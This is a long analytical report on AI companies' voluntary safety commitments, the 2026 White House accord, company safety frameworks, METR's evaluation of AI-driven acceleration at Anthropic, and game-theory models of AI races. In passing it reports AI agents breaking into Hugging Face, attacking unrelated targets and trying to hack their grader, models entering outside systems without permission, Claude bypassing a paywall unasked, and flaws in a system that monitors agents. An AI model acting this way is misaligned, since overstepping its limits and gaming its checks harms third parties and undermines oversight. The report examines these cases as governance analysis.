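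Inflection failed because it gave no evidence of what it had contributed to the industry safety working group it belonged to. That seems fair. Adobe's failure is more debatable. It had published research on fairness in AI, which the scorers did not count as safety research. But the sentence they were scoring comes from the commitment on risks to society, whose title includes avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". Adobe would have passed under the broader definition that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues used for their one-third target.

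OpenAI passed as well, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This rule makes the scoring consistent, but a company could keep its point for safety research after cutting that research by 90%.

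The promise is mostly at fault. A company that wanted people to be able to check its promise could say, "Each year we will use at least 10% of our research computing power for safety research, publish the figure by 31 March, and have an outside auditor check our calculation." The company might still define safety research too broadly, but outsiders could see the definition and argue about it.

Wang and colleagues make similar recommendations. They want future commitments to state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, and they suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months. They also want commitments to suit the company, since a promise to protect model weights means little from one that mostly doesn't develop models. They praise Anthropic for a web page listing every commitment it has made and what it has done about each. The page is Anthropic's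 own account, so it doesn't prove that the company kept its commitments, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed the White House commitments. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. No Chinese, South Korean or Emirati company had signed the White House commitments.

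The main promise was to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out the company's own policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. This was a big improvement on the promises of 2023 because it specified an action and a deadline. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework, though nobody was officially responsible for doing so.

METR later counted twelve companies with such policies. Even if all twelve were among the 16 that signed in Seoul, at least four signatories missed the deadline, unless METR overlooked some policies.

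A published framework is not always evidence that the Seoul summit made a difference. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, months before the summit, so it had already done the main thing it promised there. The deadline mattered most for companies that had not yet written a framework.

Companies also decided for themselves how strict their frameworks would be. The four-part test measures whether a company kept its promise, without assessing whether the promise was worth making. A company that published a three-page statement of good intentions on time would therefore have done better on the test than one that published a demanding policy a month late.

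### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed earlier commitments in both 2023 and 2024.

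The accord takes up a single page. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its four layers of control almost word for word. Each company will:

1. put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models during training and use, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways;
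2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The wording about hacking followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. But the companies promised only to have controls, so if a model hacks someone, its developer can say that it kept its promise and that the controls failed.

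The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*) and said they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. The 2023 commitments were due to end once regulation covered the same issues. The accord has no such provision, so a company could not easily cite a new law as a reason to drop its auditor.

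The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders has no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it "a statement of principles". Trump called it "morally binding" and thought it would work because the companies had so much to lose if something went wrong and would be "policing each other".

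Fear of a disaster gives companies a reason to be careful, but that fear was just as strong in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The idea that rivals will police one another is less convincing. A rival might want to expose a competitor's failings, but none of the four layers gives it access to that competitor's models, controls or audit reports.

### The dates set on 3 December

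When the companies signed, the accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some. CNA quotes the White House's wording, which is firmer for some steps than for others:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
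| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does, because a company that has no auditor on New Year's Day will have broken a promise that anyone can understand.

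Some of the steps commit the companies to less than they seem to. In September the companies promised to put robust controls in place, but they only have to announce a process for doing so by the end of December. They will only aim for the board review, which is the last layer of oversight.

The order is also a little odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. A sensible explanation is that an auditor with relevant experience could help a company write good standards, but the auditor would then be judging the company against standards the auditor had helped write.

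As of 4 December none of these dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept their word.

### Supporters and critics of the accord's design

With the new dates, the accord does better on the four-part test than the 2023 commitments. It names a specific act, hiring an auditor, and sets a deadline for it. It also provides for someone to check, which neither earlier set of promises did. It does worse on evidence, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study in 2027, they could probably confirm that a company had hired an auditor, but they might not be able to find out whether the auditor was alarmed.

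Zuckerberg, who is not a neutral judge, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in AI. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, makes a more detailed case for it. It argues that companies can change their controls as the technology changes, which is hard to do with a detailed statute. They can also choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any. An audit can find a weakness before it hurts anyone, and if something goes wrong, the records could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky. Cato also thinks a federal agency might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

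These are real advantages, particularly the chance of finding weaknesses early, but Cato goes too far when it says that audits will assure the public that the companies follow the highest standards of care. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies with identical controls could therefore get different verdicts, and a company that disliked its verdict could look for a more lenient auditor the next year. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but those auditors check the books against rules that the company did not write.

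Cato also has serious criticisms of the accord. It binds only its signatories, so a new developer could ignore it, and smaller companies had no say in standards that courts may one day expect them to meet. It also leaves open who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", what happens if they aren't, and whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Cato fears that this vagueness gives the president's officials too much freedom to punish AI companies, and cites the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how they might use that freedom.

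Companies have good reason to want a more precise accord, because officials can claim that a company they dislike has broken a vague promise. Vague promises also let a company claim to have kept them whatever it does, so people who worry about AI risk tend to see them as favoring the industry. A clear definition of "robust" would make it harder for companies to do too little, and would protect those that do enough from arbitrary punishment.

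The four-part test is also fairly lenient, because a promise can pass it even if nothing happens to a company that breaks it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines accountability more strictly. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make the organisation justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices meets all three conditions. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence for a device before it goes on sale, questions manufacturers, and can order a recall.

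Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. The comparison rests on one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, and does not specifically address the accord, which has more structure than most such commitments. A board committee could make executives justify themselves and, in principle, impose consequences. How much this helps depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so a committee there would find it hard to overrule him.

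The companies could fix the accord's main weakness without renegotiating it. Each could publish its auditor's name, the standards used and a summary of the findings, omitting details that would help a hacker. The government could also ask for this information. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the deadlines, and could list which companies had met them.

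## Safety rules companies write for themselves, and who checks them

A safety framework is a company's decision, made in advance, about what it will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Mountaineers make a similar decision when they agree to turn back at 2 p.m. wherever they are, because they know they will want to carry on if the summit is only an hour away. An AI company about to release a profitable model will also want to carry on, so it makes sense to set the conditions for stopping well before the model is ready.

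The companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks write the conditions in those frameworks themselves. They also decide whether a model has met those conditions, and they can change them later.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains the idea they share, which comes down to four steps:

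1. Name an ability that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Set a threshold, meaning the level of that ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough.
3. Test each new model to see whether it reaches the threshold.
4. If it does, put stronger safeguards in place, and don't release the model until they are ready.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and earlier models had needed only the second. Tests suggested that Opus 4 might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that someone might be able to use it to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

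The right safeguard depends on who might misuse the model. A novice would probably ask it questions, so filters on its answers are useful. A government weapons programme might steal the model and remove the filters, so protection against theft matters more. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A model that reached this threshold, or that could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, would need new security protections before release.

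The third step is harder than it looks because test results are uncertain. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 20 percentage points of uplift. It asks 60 novices to plan a dangerous procedure using the internet and another 60 to do it with the model's help. Six people in the first group and 15 in the second succeed, so the measured uplift is 15 points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to 28, so the true uplift could easily be above the threshold even though the best estimate is below it.

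Two companies could set the same threshold, run the same test and get the same inconclusive result, yet one would add safeguards because it can't rule out danger, while the other would release the model without them because danger hasn't been proven. A framework that doesn't specify what to do in doubtful cases leaves the most important decision until the last minute.

### Who makes the decision

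*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's analysis of the version that took effect in February 2026, says that big advances in capability at Anthropic need approval from the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, any of whom can refuse. The trust is a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year gives the decision to an internal governance body, which must judge the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level goes on general release.

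OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed not to release a model if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI went further by also requiring safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical threshold. Anthropic once had the strictest rule, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it no longer makes that pledge.

Several people with a veto are better than one, particularly if some of them don't report to the chief executive. But all of these people are part of the company or help run it. A regulator that disagreed with them would have no role in the process, and neither would the people a dangerous model might harm.

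### The power to rewrite

Anthropic had dropped a promise before. In 2023 it committed to defining the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, so that it would always know what the next danger looked like before releasing a model. When Opus 4 reached the third level, the policy included thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning-sign tests the company had also promised. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. A marked-up document on its website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it.

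Under the far more important revision of February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

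The new policy also distinguishes absolute risk, the harm a model could do, from marginal risk, the harm it adds to what rivals' models already make possible. If four companies already sell models that can help with cyberattacks, a fifth company's similar model adds little risk. This reasoning is fair for the fifth company, but each of the other four can use it too, and a company using it needs to know a good deal about its rivals' models and safeguards.

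In place of the pledge, Anthropic offered more information. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers it sees, its evidence and its precautions. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, and says it will work towards having outsiders review its reports publicly. It lists what it will do on its own separately from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

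thezvi was not satisfied. He thought Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Because the company can change the new document at any time, he concluded that it "is a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and that everything depends on trusting Anthropic. He also relayed a test from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and still doesn't meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

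Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones when nobody knew much about the models they would apply to, and a rule that turns out to measure the wrong thing should be dropped. Mountaineers can sensibly set a later turnaround time at base camp if the forecast improves, but the limit is useless if they extend it minutes before it arrives because the summit looks close. It therefore matters when a company changed its rule, and whether the change permitted something it was about to do.

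By this standard, the change to ASL-4 was a bad one. Anthropic left the promised tests out of its policy of 14 May 2025, shortly before it released the model that triggered the promise. The company can answer that it had changed its approach the previous October, but it could have announced more prominently that the old promise no longer applied. Dropping the pause pledge is harder to judge. Anthropic at least did so openly, but at a time when AI was improving quickly and the pledge was becoming more likely to matter.

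Other companies wrote an exception for competition into their rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

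OpenAI's version of the exception is better, mainly because it includes a public acknowledgement. If OpenAI said it had lowered its standards, journalists and legislators could ask which rival had forced it to and whether the excuse was true. Under Google DeepMind's wording, outsiders might not find out that the company had used the exception. Either company can use it without anyone else's agreement.

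### What companies did under strain in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and trying to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, so he has an interest in making the incident sound serious, but he also told his own industry to behave as though it had happened to every company. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

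The July incident exposed a weakness in the design of safety frameworks. Their thresholds measure what a model can do, but the problem came from what the agents tended to do with their abilities. OpenAI had left behaviours such as undermining safeguards out of its thresholds because it could not yet measure them well. The break-in also happened during testing, before any rule about releases would have applied.

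OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after the agent got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic, whose models had got into outside systems in four cases, also paused some of its riskier training. It had problems outside formal security tests as well. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) links to a report that Claude had bypassed a paywall without being asked, to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic said Claude had not touched individual voters' records.

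All of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. They are still some evidence that the companies care about more than speed, because training time is expensive and a company that cared only about speed would have fixed the particular fault and carried on. But they don't show that the companies would have paused before an incident, and nobody outside these companies can say how many warnings came before each one.

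OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted before the public had the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up a planned release, roughly as the fourth step of a framework requires, though no law forced it to.

It also had good commercial reasons. A business will not pay for an agent that might go beyond its instructions, and may sue if one does. When a fault makes a model both dangerous and hard to sell, a company doesn't have to choose between safety and profit, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if the two conflicted.

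AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them, but it is also extremely useful to the company that has it. A company whose framework required it to slow down at that point would have to give up its greatest advantage. This case would therefore reveal the most about whether companies follow their own rules, but almost all the evidence is inside the companies.

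### Evaluators with access like an employee's

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

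A one-off audit can be useful without any of this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used AI, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

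METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic had released the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion with a poor argument, and METR pointed this out months later. An embedded evaluator might have read the survey questions before the staff answered them. It would also be more likely to notice something the company had left out of its report.

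METR (2025) was already planning to assess whole companies periodically instead of focusing on single models. This approach works better because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and a review tied to releases would miss that use.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but a bank supervisor works for the regulator and has legal authority, so the bank cannot remove her over a report it dislikes. An AI company chooses its evaluators, agrees with them what they may see, and can decline to renew the arrangement. If it did so after an unfavourable report, it would attract criticism but break no law.

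Permanent access may also make evaluators too friendly with the people they evaluate. They work in the same offices and have skills that AI companies pay well for. During METR's later work at Anthropic, a METR team member was discussing a job with the company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this, that the person turned down the offer, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR handled this properly, but similar conflicts will arise because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI and many of the jobs for them are at frontier AI companies.

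In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Apollo Research has been checking OpenAI's claims that its models do not secretly work against the company. An earlier exercise at OpenAI suggests why such checks are useful. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks there and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's own agents. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

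Even an evaluator who works inside a company's offices depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's main technical contact at the company may have made its staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says this work began before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it. But the work is closer to what Amodei proposed than the May review was. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, staffing and computing power, as well as test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

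METR published its results on 5 November and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

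Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, partly explain METR's high figure. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Someone watching only the company's public releases would have seen less of the acceleration.

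The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look more impressive.

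Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls in October, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for a different model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would not be improving its models 12 times faster.

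Suppose a researcher spends five days of an experiment writing code and five waiting for a model to train. If AI makes her 12 times faster at writing code, that part takes about ten hours, counting a day as 24 hours, but the training still takes five days. The whole experiment now takes about 5.4 days, so she gets results less than twice as fast. She may also have run the best experiments first, in which case the extra ones will teach her less.

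METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have risen to only about 1.2. This calculation is rough because, as METR stressed, the 80% is very uncertain. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure either.

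Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them with research and made few important contributions entirely by itself, though there were signs that this could soon change. METR also looked for significant obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found none. It was not confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

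The acceleration contrasts awkwardly with Amodei's call in September for AI companies to slow down. But most of the progress METR measured happened before he published his essay, so the contrast doesn't show that he was insincere. Someone would have to repeat the measurement to find out whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing information, and it disclosed both in the report. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redacted material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details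 of possible obstacles, and forecasts.

McCandlish explained the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right choice.

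The argument about a road map is good, because if one company has found a way to make AI improve much faster, people worried about the speed should not want every other company to learn it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals shortly before it plans to sell shares to the public. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing text was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

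METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A verified percentage would have been the best evidence available about how much safety research a leading company does. It's hard to see how a rival could use that figure to train a better model, so the omission is difficult to explain as a safety measure. Anthropic may have had another reason, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety work, but outsiders still depend on the company's own figures.

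Anthropic could let more people examine the evidence without revealing its secrets to rivals. A government body with suitable security could read METR's full report of about 100 pages and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report. Alternatively, a second group of evaluators could review the full text under the same confidentiality rules as METR. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would no longer rely on METR alone, which needs Anthropic's permission to continue its work.

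METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, which gives it some protection against pressure. But it accepts access and free use of their models, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR criticised them anyway, which makes its other conclusions more credible.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, but one still below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated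 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

The public sentence was defensible if read very literally, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurement was too imprecise to support an honest claim to know that the true figure was below 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

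In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

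These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A company that waits to acknowledge the warning until it is sure the danger is real loses the time the warning was meant to provide. That is a good reason to treat an early threshold as crossed when the evidence is close, as it was here, even if the current models are safe enough.

McCandlish responded on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he did not say whether Anthropic considered the threshold crossed. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stands in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures. METR can publish its opinion, but Anthropic owns the policy and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and what the company must do about it.

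## Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

An AI company that slows down to make its models safer loses sales and possibly staff, while everyone shares the benefit. That benefit may be small if its rivals carry on. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

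### Two companies and one choice

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to be careful or fast. The table gives one company's payoff in invented points.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 0 |
| It is fast | 4 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, a company earns 4 points by being fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it earns 1 point by being fast and 0 by being careful. Being fast is better either way, so both companies choose it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Promises don't help, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by being fast.

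Now suppose that inspectors catch a fast company with probability q and fine it 2 points. This lowers its average payoff from being fast by 2q points. Against a careful rival, the company gets 4 − 2q on average if it is fast and 3 if it is careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 1 − 2q on average if it is fast and 0 if it is careful. In both cases, being careful is better once q is more than one half.

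More generally, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1 to deter cheating. A fine of 10 points would work even if inspectors caught only slightly more than one cheat in ten. Without a fine, even perfect inspection would change nothing unless bad publicity was a large enough penalty.

Playing the game repeatedly can also make it worthwhile to be careful. Suppose the companies play every year, and each is careful until the other is fast, then is fast every year after that. A company that cheats gains 1 point this year but loses 2 points in every later year, so it should stay careful if it values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. This works only if each company can see what the other did. It also fails if one fast year could win the whole market permanently, as some people expect with AI that improves itself.

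### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

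Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.6. Both know this, and each thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the most its lead allows. That leaves it with a score of 0.6, which the runner-up can't beat even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If the runner-up's capability were 0.8, the chance would be 90%.

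Less hostility makes the race safer. Suppose the runner-up thinks a safe victory for the leader is half as good as its own. The leader can now raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers its score to 0.3. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, leaving it less than a 30% chance of earning 1 point. It does better by letting the leader win, which gives it a 60% chance of earning half a point. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

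The number of teams matters because the leading team is usually less far ahead when it has many rivals than when it has one. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the teams are as hostile as possible.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
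| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the danger. This happens because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how many precautions it has to drop to stay ahead. Extra teams are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead, skill would matter more, and many leaders would be far enough ahead to take every precaution and still win.

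*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. But the two models are about different uses of information. A company that wants to win can use news of a rival's progress to decide which safety precautions to skip, while a company that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival is cheating. An outside assessor could confirm that a company stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how good its AI models are, which would meet the second need without adding to the danger.

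All these models simplify a lot. AI companies sell many products over many years, and several can make money at the same time, so coming second is rarely as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries rather than companies, and varies how bad it is to lose. In its model, a country under a moratorium has a safety level of 1, and a country that races has 0.85.

Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of disaster and, if disaster is avoided, racing against a country that has paused raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Count a safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0. If losing safely is worth 0.8, pausing has an expected value of 0.90 and racing has 0.82. If losing safely is worth nothing, pausing has 0.50 and racing has 0.68. So a player who fears disaster more than second place may want to stop out of self-interest alone.

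People in a race may not weigh the odds calmly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players in a two-person race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. It found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. The players were volunteers in a simplified game, not executives with boards and lawyers, but the result suggests that a company's promise to be careful is least reliable when a rival has just overtaken it.

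### What would make cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to numbers in the game above:

1. Shared upside: both companies gain more from being careful together (the 3 is higher).
2. Low exposure: a careful company loses less if its rival is fast (the 0 is higher).
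3. Low advantage: a company gains less by being fast while its rival is careful (the 4 is lower).
4. Shared downside: both companies lose more if both are fast (the 1 is lower).

The fifth is trust that the other company will be careful. Trust doesn't help in the original game, but it can decide the outcome once the payoffs change. If being careful together is worth 5 points instead of 3, a company does best to match whatever it expects its rival to do. Being careful and being fast are equally good when it thinks there is a 50% chance its rival will be careful.

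The more rivals a company has, the more it needs to trust each one. If it has five rivals and a single fast one would spoil the agreement, a 90% chance that each will be careful means only a 59% chance that all five will be. At 85% each, the chance falls to 44%, and the company should race even though it trusts each rival.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on the same work by Askell and her colleagues, when cooperation fails, every company spends less on safety than it would like, and their positions in the race stay about the same. This is a good argument for an agreement, since the companies give up safety for almost no competitive advantage.

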